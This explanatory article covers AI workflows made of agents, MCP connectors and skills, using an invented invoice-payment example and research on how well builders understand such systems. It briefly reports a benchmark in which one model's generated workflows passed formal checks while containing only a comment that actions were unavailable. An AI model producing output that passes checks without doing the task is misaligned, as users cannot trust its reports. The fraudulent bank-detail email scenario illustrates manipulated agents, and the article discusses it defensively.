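# Understanding AI workflows built from many agents and tools

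## What these workflows are made of and how people come to build them

An AI workflow is an arrangement of language models, agents, tools and rules that together carry out a task, such as answering customer email or entering receipts into a firm's accounts. Some writers call it a chain or a pipeline. The idea is older than language models. Platforms for robotic process automation and business process management have long let trained office staff connect ready-made blocks on a canvas, often without writing code. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), many of these platforms now offer blocks that call an AI agent, which might draft a reply to a customer, summarise a message or pass it to the right colleague. An event or a schedule usually starts the workflow, which then runs unattended.

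The builder of such a workflow is whoever assembles it and switches it on, whether or not they can program. Builders today can get nearly every part from other people, including links to outside services from online marketplaces, instructions written by strangers, and whole published workflows. Getting the parts to run together takes little effort, but it is much less clear whether the builder can still predict what the workflow will do, explain what it has done, and say what it could do under other circumstances.

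### The parts, in an invented example

We will use a made-up example throughout. A small firm gets its suppliers' invoices by email. Its office manager, who does not program, has assembled a workflow that checks the invoices and pays them.

A records agent is at the centre of the workflow and maintains the firm's list of vendors. An agent is a language model that chooses its own next action in a loop, using tools, which are functions it can call to do things such as read a file or send a message. The records agent has one tool for looking up a vendor and another for changing a vendor's entry, including the bank details. It can also call a payment tool, which pays the recorded amount to the recorded account.

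The agent receives invoices through a mail connector. A connector is a ready-made link between an agent and an outside service, and it usually offers several tools. This one can search the mailbox, open a message and fetch an attachment. Most connectors describe their tools to agents using the same open standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. A connector that follows the standard is called an MCP server, even when it is only a small program on the builder's own computer.

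When an invoice comes from a supplier the firm does not know, the records agent gives the name to a research subagent, which looks the supplier up on the web and reports back. An agent that gives work to other agents is called an orchestrator, and the agents that receive the work are its subagents. For the orchestrator, using a subagent is much like calling a tool, because it sends a request and gets text back. But the subagent runs its own loop, with its own tools, to produce that text.

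The last part is a skill the office manager found online, which tells the agent how to reconcile each invoice amount with its order. A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from tools: a tool makes an operation available, while a skill explains when to use which operation, in what order, and what to do when something fails.

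In practice, a skill is a folder. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a short description and the instructions. The agent compares the description with its task, reads the instructions if they seem to apply, and follows them. A skill therefore works through text that the model reads, and this text varies in completeness. Nearly half of the 11,497 software-engineering skills that Cao and colleagues gathered from public marketplaces had no clear instructions for use, and about as many gave no examples.

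### One tool call, step by step

The records agent acts on the world outside the model only through tool calls. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes the steps in a call. Suppose the agent has opened an invoice from Harlow Paper and needs to find out whether the firm knows the company.

1. The software around the model sends it the conversation so far together with the tool list. For each tool the list gives a name, normally a description in plain language, and a schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The lookup tool accepts one, the vendor's name.
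2. The model picks a tool and writes its arguments. Its reply is a small piece of structured text that names the lookup tool and contains "Harlow Paper".
3. The software reads this request and runs the function. The model itself never runs anything.
4. The software adds the result, here a vendor number, an address and a bank account, to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
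5. The model reads the result and either asks for another tool or finishes. The loop goes on for as long as its replies contain requests.

An MCP server adds two standard messages to this. The software sends tools/list to get a list of the server's tools, and tools/call to pass on the model's choice. When the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a new version of the standard in July 2026, they included a short sample call that names a tool, "search", and supplies one argument, "otters". They also reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the software kits programmers use to build such servers and the programs that talk to them.

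The model sees the tool's schema and result, but not the code that runs in between. If the lookup tool also copied every query to a stranger's computer, nothing in the conversation would show it. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires software to treat a server's descriptions of its tools' behavior as untrusted unless the server is trustworthy. It also allows a server to change its list of tools. For some tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the whole loop of calls and results on its own machines, outside the builder's software, and a single request may trigger several searches before the builder's software gets a response.

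The loop is also why nobody can predict the order of the calls. In a fixed script, the author sets the order: open the message, look up the vendor, compare the amounts, pay. The author also writes in any exceptions, so anyone who can read the script can follow every route through it. An agent has no such list of routes. The model chooses each call based on everything in the conversation so far, including results that weren't available when the workflow was switched on. An invoice from a familiar supplier might lead to four calls. If the next supplier mentions that it has changed banks, its invoice might lead to nine, including a web search and an edit to the vendor records.

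If the research subagent counts as a tool, the records agent has seven tools: three for mail, two for records, one for payment and one for research. A run of one to six calls can then follow any of 137,256 different sequences, not counting variations in the arguments the model might write. Most of those sequences make no sense and will never occur, but neither the tool list nor anything else in the workflow described so far excludes them.

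### Finding parts, or having them written

*ALLOY* (2025), a paper on building workflows by demonstration, lists code and low-code platforms among the established ways of making a workflow. Writing code takes programming skill. Platforms such as Dify, Coze and n8n let builders arrange blocks instead, but builders still need to spell out their procedure as logical steps. ALLOY instead lets people perform the task once and derives the workflow from what they did, and other methods require even less from them.

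A builder who wants a mail connector can search a marketplace, read a short description, install the first plausible result and give it access to the mailbox. In October, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) published MCPacific, a map of the supply of these connectors, in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*. They collected 368,754 usable listings from 17 marketplaces and merged those that pointed to the same project, which left 124,267 unique MCP servers. From the source code they extracted 1,328,233 tools, or about twelve per server among those whose code they could analyse.

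Counting the tools required going to the source code, because marketplaces rarely list the tools that a server offers. They usually put the whole server under a broad heading such as Communication, so a builder who installs a connector to read mail may find out only later that it can also delete mail. The count leaves out closed-source servers and those that run only remotely, and it covers only seven programming languages. Some of the tools it includes may have no users.

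Choosing among the results is harder than finding them, because tools with similar descriptions can differ in ways the descriptions don't show. Eighteen of the tools on the map send an email through Gmail. Their projects had from 0 to 1,015 stars on GitHub, which hosts most of this code, and had last been updated 15 to 480 days earlier. In 60% of the groups of comparable tools, some projects were actively maintained and others were not. The researchers also compared pairs of tools that do the same job in the same programming language. In 41% of these pairs, one tool's main function was more than 2.5 times as complex as the other's.

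Every connector also lengthens the list of tools the model has to choose from. In a test on 100 tasks with about 15 tools each, the model GPT-5.6-Luna reached the pass mark on 61%. With 30 random tools added to the list, it reached 64%, and with 50 added, 54%. The rise to 64% is a reminder of how much results on 100 tasks can vary by chance, but the drop to 54% suggests that a connector can do some harm even if the workflow never uses it.

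Skills have also spread quickly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed OpenAI's own data on Codex, its agent for programming and office work. The share of weekly users who had invoked at least one skill in the preceding seven days rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. These figures include skills preinstalled by OpenAI, but much of the growth came from plugins and from skills that users or their organisations added. The number of users grew fastest among people who are not developers. More than a tenth of all users had three or more agents running at once at some point in the week. A Codex plugin can package several skills with settings for MCP servers, so one installation may add both instructions and connectors.

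The shortest way to build a workflow is to describe the goal and have a model choose the parts and connect them. *CHATDIFY* (Fan and Ma, 2026) presents a system that does this for Dify with three agents. A planner breaks the request into steps and selects the blocks. An executor fills in each block's settings and connects the blocks. A reviewer checks for missing fields and broken connections, runs the workflow on a test input in an isolated copy of the platform, and has a language model judge whether the output fits the request. If the reviewer finds faults, the workflow goes back for repair, for up to three rounds.

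One of their sample requests, two sentences long, is for a report on public opinion based on the latest news about a user's keywords, with the sentiment of each article. In the resulting workflow, the user enters keywords, a time range and a maximum number of articles, although the request mentions only the first of these. The workflow then searches the news, runs generated code to extract and check the web addresses, reads the articles in parallel, assesses the sentiment of each and compiles the report, all without the person who wrote the request having to look at the code.

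ChatDify succeeded on 96%, 91% or 75% of 100 tasks, depending on which of three models it used. When Fan and Ma simply prompted the same models for a workflow, the rates were only 43%, 13% and 15%. Much of the improvement came from test-running the workflows and judging the results. Without that stage, ChatDify's rates fell to 73%, 71% and 44%. The marking was lenient, because each workflow was tested on only one case and judged by the same model that had written it. Fan and Ma warn that the rates may be too high.

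A stricter test produced much lower figures. In *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 29 requests drawn from real use of an IBM automation platform. They first checked whether each generated workflow was well formed, meaning that it passed the platform's checks and displayed correctly. With the better of two generation methods, 74.1% to 97.8% of attempts were well formed, depending on the model. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether the well-formed workflows did what the user had asked. The best of the six models satisfied 55.2% of the requests. The model with the highest rate of well-formed workflows, 97.8%, satisfied only 6.9% of the requests. It had often produced a workflow containing only a comment that the necessary actions were unavailable, which passes every formal check.

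The six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the judge read the workflows without running them, so the 55.2% figure is weak evidence of what the best current models would achieve. The gap between the two measurements is more informative. When a generated workflow opens on the canvas without an error message, the builder knows only that it is well formed, and Wrenn and colleagues conclude that a person should still review it before it runs.

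### What 6,003 public templates look like

Builders can also start from a template, a finished workflow that others can import and adapt. n8n, a platform with a visual editor, keeps a large public library of templates. To use one, a builder loads a file, connects the firm's accounts and switches the workflow on. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), a study separate from the MCPacific map, analysed 6,003 templates from this library, each with at least one language-model component. The sample excludes duplicates and templates with fewer than two working blocks.

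Every template is a structured text file that records the blocks, their settings and their connections, so a program can turn it into a graph. Only 23.27% of the graphs were straight lines. Others branched and merged again (22.32%), contained loops (18.92%) or fell into separate pieces (18.74%). These shapes come from the connections that determine which block runs next. n8n also has connections that attach a model, a memory or a set of tools to an agent, and the collection contains more than 20,000 of them. These show what an agent may use but not when, so even a complete drawing of the workflow doesn't show the order of an agent's calls.

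The researchers then gave each template one label for how model output reaches the outside world. A program started at each language-model block, followed the connections for up to six steps, and noted whether they led to an outside action, such as sending a message or writing to a database, and what came in between.

| What stands between model output and an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
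| Some logic: a condition, a format check, a branch | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Nothing the program could detect | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| The program found no path to an outside action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| A person's approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| The program could not trace a language-model block | 372 | 6.20% |

How Tang and colleagues assigned the labels limits what the percentages show. They put a template in the approval group if any path had an approval step, even if another path went around it, so the 2.78% may include workflows that a person controls only in part. It may also miss some approvals, because the program counted only dedicated approval blocks and explicit phrases such as "wait for approval", not a bare "review" or "confirm". The 26.52% is a low estimate of how often output goes straight to an action, because a template with one direct path and one path through a condition counts as logic.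 A block that only formats the model's answer also counts as logic, although it doesn't check whether the answer is right. Many of the outside actions are harmless, though, such as adding a row to a spreadsheet.

A manual check of 200 templates confirmed that the program had traced the paths correctly. But the program examined only the workflows' design files, which cannot show how often a branch runs, what the model writes on a given day or what an importer changes before switching the workflow on. Public templates also lean towards tutorials and demonstrations. The workflows that firms depend on are mostly private and may well contain more approval steps. Still, an importer who changes nothing runs the published design, which seldom requires anyone's approval before it acts. For comparison, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool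 call.

One template in the library closely resembles the invented invoice workflow. It takes invoices that staff upload to the chat service Slack, converts them to text and has a Claude model pick out the vendor and the amounts. Ordinary code then repairs the format, sets duplicates aside and compares each invoice with the entries in a database. Doubtful cases go to a person on Slack, who approves the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archives it. Tang and colleagues note that the automatic checks mostly catch output that is malformed, duplicated or ambiguous, and do not fully verify it against the original document, so a wrong amount in the right format can get through. The template would record that amount in a table of payments, whereas the office manager's workflow would pay it.

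## Testing whether the builder understands the workflow

Suppose the office manager's workflow has run for a month and paid every supplier the right amount. The manager would probably claim to understand it. That could mean being able to predict what the workflow will do with an invoice it has never handled. It could also mean being able to explain a past run, such as why the agent paid Harlow Paper on Tuesday and left another supplier's invoice unpaid. Or it could mean knowing what to change to get a different result, such as which instruction to edit so that the agent stops paying invoices without order numbers.

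People who can do one of these things often can't do the others. The manager may have watched a few dozen invoices go through and noticed that the agent pays small ones at once and sets large ones aside. The manager could then predict from size alone and be right almost every time. But the agent may ignore size and pay the small invoices quickly because they come from regular suppliers, whose orders are easy to match. In that case the manager would give the wrong reason for any particular payment, and asking a supplier to split a large invoice in two wouldn't get it paid any sooner.

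A manager can also explain what an agent did without being able to predict what it will do next. Suppose the agent has paid one invoice twice. The manager finds in the record of the run that the supplier sent a reminder with the invoice attached again, and that the agent treated it as a new invoice. That explains the double payment, but the manager still can't tell whether next month's reminder will cause another, because the model makes a new decision each time based on what the conversation contains at that point.

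The manager knows that disconnecting the payment tool will stop all payments, even without knowing how the agent chooses its actions. In an emergency, this knowledge is more useful than a good explanation. The effects of finer changes are harder to predict. If the manager adds "never pay an invoice twice" to the agent's instructions, they can only find out whether the line works by running some reminders through the workflow.

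Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, observed a similar split among ten experienced developers who used the coding agent GitHub Copilot to add features to a web application they had never seen. Automated tests checked whether the features worked. The developers also explained how they had worked and how their solution functioned, and three language models with access to the submitted code graded the explanations. Eight of the ten developers ranked in the same half of the group for both test results and explanations. But one developer passed 112 of the 136 tests and scored 0 out of 14 for understanding, admitting, "I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding.

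This evidence is limited because it comes from only two people, and the explanation score covers only the first two of six tasks. Still, the developer who scored 0 clearly produced working code without being able to explain it. This developer had asked the agent to check its own work in nearly 30% of prompts, which may have improved the code but evidently didn't help the developer explain it.

### Feeling that one understands

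Builders can't tell whether they understand a workflow just by asking themselves. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they know how things work in much more detail than they do. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the illusion, their participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. For four of the items they then wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated their understanding again.

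People rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it in writing. They overestimated themselves more on mechanisms than on film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found that experts also overestimate their understanding.

One likely cause is that being able to use a thing feels like knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" That person wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, the office manager may know perfectly how to connect the mailbox, install the skill and switch the workflow on without knowing how the agent picks its next tool.

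Explanations from an AI system don't reliably help people understand it. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) had people judge a system that answered questions about pictures, sometimes giving it greyscale images so that it couldn't see colours. Explanations generally made the system seem more competent, however well it actually performed, although the researchers had expected them to make the weakness easier to spot. In an experiment by Chromik and colleagues, which *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises, users who read explanations of a model's behaviour felt they understood it but did poorly when predicting its decisions in new cases. Neither experiment involved a workflow, but an office manager who asks the agent why it paid an invoice will also get a fluent answer, and should be equally wary of feeling that they understand the workflow.

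Trying to explain the workflow to someone else lowers a builder's confidence that they understand it. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that people also become less confident that they understand something after trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon. So the builder may learn to be careful without learning which part of the workflow they had wrong.

### When people can predict a complex algorithm

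People can sometimes predict a system very well without knowing its mechanism. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos et al., 2026) proposes that this depends on three conditions. The algorithm must be available, meaning the idea behind it comes easily to mind in the setting where people meet it. It must be compact, meaning it follows a single idea or several that people already treat as one, such as likes, views and retweets as "engagement". And it must be aligned, which here means only that it applies the idea as the person would. According to the theory, people can predict any algorithm that meets all three conditions, however complicated it is inside, and can't predict one that fails any of them.

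To test this, the researchers built 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from the social network X and recruited 1,250 people in the United States, about 50 for each algorithm. They preregistered the experiment, putting their hypothesis on record beforehand. Each participant saw a feed with highly ranked posts at the top and very low-ranked ones at the bottom, and learned nothing else about the algorithm. They then practised on pairs of new posts, guessing which one the algorithm would rank higher and learning whether they were right. In the final round they did the same without feedback.

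| Ranking rule | How it works | What should make it hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Most likes | A simple count | Nothing |
| Best writing | A rating by the language model GPT-4o | Nothing |
| Most commas relative to other punctuation | A simple count | Hardly anyone thinks of commas |
| Likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views | Simple arithmetic | The parts don't form one idea |
| Most likes, with random noise added | A count plus chance | The results stray from the idea |

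Participants picked the right post 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions. For the other twenty they averaged 54%, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 79.6% on the hardest of the five and 61.6% on the easiest of the twenty, so the two groups didn't overlap. For example, people predicted a large language model's opinion of writing quality better than they predicted a count of commas. Meeting only one or two of the conditions made no significant difference. The researchers judged which algorithms met which conditions, and some cases were borderline, but the gap is too wide for those judgments to explain much of it.

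Here too, some participants could predict what the algorithm would do without being able to explain it. 8% predicted at least 80% of the pairs correctly but described a rule with little or no resemblance to the real one. One woman scored 87% by always putting the shorter post on top, although her algorithm used the ratio of likes, retweets and views and ignored length. Length happened to correlate with that ratio among these posts. A rule like hers works only while the correlation holds, just as the manager's rule about small invoices works only until a regular supplier sends a large one.

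More than 50 other participants reported adding factors to their theories after getting practice questions wrong, and people who named several factors seldom said how they combined. One thought the answer "had something to do with views, retweets, date posted" and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. Such a theory is hard to disprove because it predicts almost nothing. Builders can easily form a similar theory of their own workflow, such as that the outcome depends on the supplier, the amount, and sometimes the wording of the email.

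Encouragingly, the size of the model needn't matter in a workflow. If one step asks a language model whether a message is an invoice, the office manager can predict the answers well, because an invoice is a single, familiar idea that most people would apply in the same way. The reconciliation skill is less promising. The manager may never have thought of its rules for part deliveries or rounding, and those rules may not add up to a single idea. An instruction to hold "suspicious" invoices would fail the third condition, since people disagree about what is suspicious.

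The accuracy figures don't carry over. Participants chose between two posts that the researchers had taken from opposite ends of the ranking, whereas an agent with seven tools can do many things with an invoice. The feed algorithms also stayed the same throughout, and each did a single job, but each step in a workflow passes its output to the next. If the manager could predict each of five steps 85% of the time, and mistakes at different steps were independent, the manager would get the whole sequence right only 44% of the time. The office manager most needs to foresee errors, and Popowski and colleagues add that this often takes knowledge of a system's internals that predicting its normal behaviour does not.

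### What builders and users report

Most research on people who work with agents has asked how well those people feel they understand the agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood their agent's behaviour, while 62.6% doubted that agents really do what they claim to be doing, so at least 41 of the 115 gave both answers. Both can be true, since someone who knows how agents fail has good reason to doubt them. But nearly half of the people interviewed, who could explain themselves more fully, described their understanding as partial or absent. They were confident about what they could see, such as changed files and logs, and much less confident about the rest. One said of subagents' instructions, "you can't really perceive that".

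Builders of multi-agent workflows have particular trouble explaining results. For *XAGEN*, a paper on the debugging tool of the same name, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners at one multinational company, most of them developers. One described a loop of three agents and couldn't say which of them should get the credit for a result. Another suggested that perhaps two out of five agents had changed anything, while the rest "were just checking around". A third had noticed that agents carry on to the end even when something has clearly gone wrong, so a finished run is poor evidence of success. One developer sometimes waited ten minutes to check a fix, which made it slow to find out what to change.

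People also use analogies to understand these systems. For *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025), Naik, Toombs and colleagues interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built or tried out multi-agent tools. Many thought of the agents as a team of specialists, like the carpenter, electrician and plumber who build a house. Others compared them to software components. The team analogy helps with dividing up work, but it may raise false expectations. A plumber who is stuck will normally tell someone, whereas some interviewees had seen agents repeat the same useless cycle until a person noticed.

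Newcomers start with even less understanding. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who had never used an agent try two commercial ones, Operator and Manus, on tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. They formed their idea of what the agent could do mainly from its results. Such trial and error is a reasonable way to learn if the results are easy to judge, but here they often weren't. Fourteen people ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent, and many didn't notice the errors when they happened. "I didn't realize it was failing," one of them said. Others blamed their own computer's security settings. Most were still impressed with the agents.

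A misunderstanding can cause harm even when nothing visibly fails. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a proposal for a research workshop, mentions users who believe that a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore, which programmers use to keep files out of their shared code. These users may unwittingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

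Nobody seems to have published a study that scores builders' predictions of what their own AI workflows will do. Studies of workflow-building tools tend to measure other things. *FlowForge* (2025), for example, compares two interfaces for creating multi-agent workflows by the quality of the results, the time people took, their ratings and what they said as they worked. The closest precedent concerns simple if-then automations, such as switching on a light when a door opens. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), 153 people read ready-made rules and predicted what the rules would do. Half of the rules contained a bug, and most of the ten types of bug made the behaviour harder to predict correctly. An agent's builder doesn't have short, fixed and fully visible rules like these to read, so there is little reason to expect better predictions.

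### A test with 20 inputs

Any builder can test how well they understand their own workflow in an afternoon. They take 20 inputs that the workflow has never processed, write down what they expect it to do with each, run them all and count how many predictions were right.

The office manager should use the next 20 invoices to arrive, because a hand-picked set is likely to contain too many clear cases. None of them should have been used to set up or adjust the workflow. Each prediction has to be specific enough for a colleague to mark it, such as "pays £412 to the account on file and leaves the vendor's entry alone" rather than "handles it correctly". During the test, a stand-in should replace the payment tool and record each request without sending any money.

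The manager also has to write the predictions down before the run, because it is easy to feel that one expected a result after seeing it. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends preregistration to scientists for similar reasons, as a tool well suited to exposing such illusions.

Suppose 14 of the 20 predictions turn out to be right. That is 70%, but with so few invoices the figure is rough. What the manager would like to know is the true rate, meaning the share of correct predictions over a very large number of similar invoices. A common way to estimate the range is the Wilson 95% confidence interval:

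(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, 0.7, n is the number of predictions, 20, and z is 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence. The result is 0.668 ± 0.187, or roughly 48% to 85%, so the manager might be wrong about anywhere from one in seven invoices to about half of them. Getting 20 out of 20 right would put the true rate at 84% or more. With 70 right out of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 78%.

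The score also needs a baseline. If the workflow pays 16 of the 20 invoices, anyone who writes "pays it" twenty times will get 16 right. A manager who gets 14 right has done worse than someone who knows only that the workflow usually pays.

The manager also learns little about unusual invoices from ordinary ones. If one invoice in 50 announces a new bank account, a batch of 20 has a 67% chance of containing none. The manager should therefore make up a few unusual cases, such as a changed bank account, a reminder for a paid invoice or a bill in a foreign currency. These should be scored separately, because mixing them in would distort the estimate for everyday work.

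With small additions, the exercise can also test whether the manager can explain what the workflow did and predict the effects of changes. For some of the invoices, the manager can write down why they think the workflow acted as it did, then open the record of the run and compare. The manager can also change one thing and predict which results will differ. Someone who thinks that the agent holds large invoices could take five that it paid, raise the amount on both the invoice and the matching order, and run them again. If the agent still pays all five, size probably wasn't the reason for the holds. The manager would be wise to run each version more than once, because a model can treat the same invoice differently from one run to the next.

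### The objection from ordinary engineering

Engineers could reasonably reply that this asks for something they have never had, since they rely all the time on parts they don't understand. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a vending machine. Most people know only that the snack they choose will drop into the opening after they pay, and that is enough to use it. Keil, who also described the illusion of explanatory depth, suggests in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that scientists' own understanding may have gaps much like those of laypeople, and that science succeeds because scientists learn to rely on what others understand. One of the early adopters whom Naik and colleagues interviewed took this view of agents, saying "it's just like software", where the best parts are small functions with "a very predictable output".

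The objection is right that the office manager doesn't need to know how banks settle payments or what goes on inside a language model. But relying on a part without knowing how it works inside is possible because the part has a precise and stable contract, a statement of what it needs and what it will do in return. The vending machine's contract is precise enough that anyone can tell whether the machine has met it, and stable enough that it will be the same tomorrow. The contract of the payment tool in the invoice workflow is nearly as precise and stable, since the tool pays the recorded amount to the recorded account.

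The research subagent has no such contract. Its description, "looks suppliers up on the web and reports back", doesn't specify what it does when two companies share a name, or when the only source is the supplier's own website. Many tool descriptions are just as vague. Contracts can also change when a connector's maintainer changes its tools or a provider replaces the model behind an agent. Naik and colleagues themselves point out that agents are unlikely to give the predictable outputs that the comparison with software assumes.

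For parts like these, a prediction test can partly make up for the missing contract. It gives the builder an estimate of how far they can rely on the part, but only for the kinds of input they tried and only until something changes. A builder with limited time should therefore test the subagent and the skill, and mostly trust the payment tool.

Even precise contracts for every part wouldn't be enough to predict what the whole workflow does. Suppose a thief poses as Harlow Paper and emails a new bank account number, and the records agent accepts it as genuine. The records tool correctly stores the number, and the payment tool correctly pays the recorded amount into that account, so the money goes to the thief.

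## Choosing how many agents to use

The thief got the money because the records agent could change a supplier's bank account and then pay into it in the same run. The office manager could have built the workflow differently. A builder first decides what will set the order of the steps: a fixed script that calls a language model at certain points, one agent with tools and skills, or several agents that hand work to each other. The builder knows less in advance about what the workflow will do with one agent than with a script, and less still with several agents, so there should be a good reason for each move away from a script.

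### What the builder can know before the first run

In a script for the invoices, a model could read each email and extract the supplier, the amount and the bank account. The script would then check that the supplier is on file, that the account matches the one on file and that the amount matches the order. It would pay the invoice if all three checks succeeded and otherwise pass it to the office manager.

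A message can go through this script in only five ways: it isn't an invoice, it fails one of the three checks, or it leads to a payment. The manager can be sure that the script will never pay into an account that isn't on file, even if the model misreads an invoice. An invoice with the thief's account number would have failed the second check.

However, a script handles only the cases its author thought of. If Harlow Paper bills two part deliveries on one invoice, the amount matches neither order and the manager has to sort it out. A single agent could search the mailbox for the second order and add up the amounts itself. The tool list would still limit what the agent can do, but the manager wouldn't know in advance which of the more than 137,000 sequences counted earlier it would follow.

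This freedom can improve results. *Freehand* (Luo, 2026) tested a harness (the software that runs an agent's loop) that gives the model little more than a command line and its own memory. With leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it outscored each company's own harness in all 11 settings, by 5.1 points on average and at 49% lower cost. With weaker models, the companies' harnesses scored higher, so builders who use a cheap model have more to gain from fixing steps in advance. Builders can also tell very little about what an agent might do from a tool list that includes a command line, because a command line can delete a file as easily as open one.

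With several agents, the builder also can't know in advance what they will tell each other, because the orchestrator writes its requests during the run and each subagent decides what to report. Suppose the research subagent has two tools, one for searching the web and one for opening pages. In a run of one to six calls, it can call them in 126 different sequences, but the records agent sees only the final report.

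Using several agents has advantages, though. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* points out that everything an agent reads in a long session stays in its context window, the text the model takes into account at each step, which makes the session slower and more expensive. A subagent can do a side task in its own window and return only the result. Several subagents can also work at the same time, and the builder can give each one only the tools it needs. Limiting their tools restores some certainty, since a subagent without a payment tool can't itself pay anyone.

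### A controlled comparison

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), for 260 configurations in total. On each benchmark, all designs had the same prompts and tools and a matched budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which the agents in a team had to divide among themselves.

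| Design | How the agents communicate | Turns per task | Coordination overhead (extra turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Not applicable | 7.2 | 0% |
| Independent | Each works alone, and a final step joins the answers without checking them | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralised | All of them debate in rounds | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results | 27.7 | 285% |
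| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some messages between subagents | 44.3 | 515% |

The hybrid teams took 6.2 times as many turns (rounds of reasoning and response) as a single agent and on average succeeded slightly less often. Across all the benchmarks and team designs, using a team lowered the success rate by an average of 0.3%, but the effect depended heavily on the task. The changes in the next table are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

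| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (a junior analyst's work) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench (common office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
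| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The financial tasks divide naturally. One subagent can read the regulatory news while another searches company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. But to make a wall in Minecraft, agents have to look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft, in that order. The teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and they used up their budget on messages.

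Kim and colleagues' main rule of thumb is that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. They call the rule their most robust finding, although the evidence for the term that measures it most directly in their statistical model was only suggestive after they corrected for testing many terms at once. A low success rate doesn't guarantee that a team will help. Single agents scored below 35% on three of the benchmarks, but teams made a large difference only on Finance Agent.

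The statistical model identified the best design for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, but those configurations came from the same six benchmarks. The model predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark it had no data from, so builders can't rely on the formula for their own tasks. They can still measure how often a single agent succeeds and check whether the work divides into independent parts.

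The "error amplification" factor of 17.2 that Kim and colleagues report for independent teams is a poor reason to choose one design over another. The factor estimates how much extra work arises when agents fail to coordinate, and it was 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, so 17.2 doesn't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often. In the study's statistical model, neither the factor itself (p = 0.658) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.332) was statistically significant. Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.022), but each design has just one value of the factor for all six benchmarks, so this effect is hard to separate from the designs' other differences.

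The study has other limits. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks. The token budgets may not have matched completely, since Kim and colleagues report that single agents had about five times as many successes per token as hybrid teams. That could hardly happen if both used the same number of tokens and succeeded about equally often.

### When a team can spend more

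Adding agents usually raises the total cost. In *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), Vals AI tested two recent models, GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a coding benchmark, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four settings. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Zhang (2026) found that subagents working in parallel on whole programs passed 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests, at up to 3.8 times the cost.

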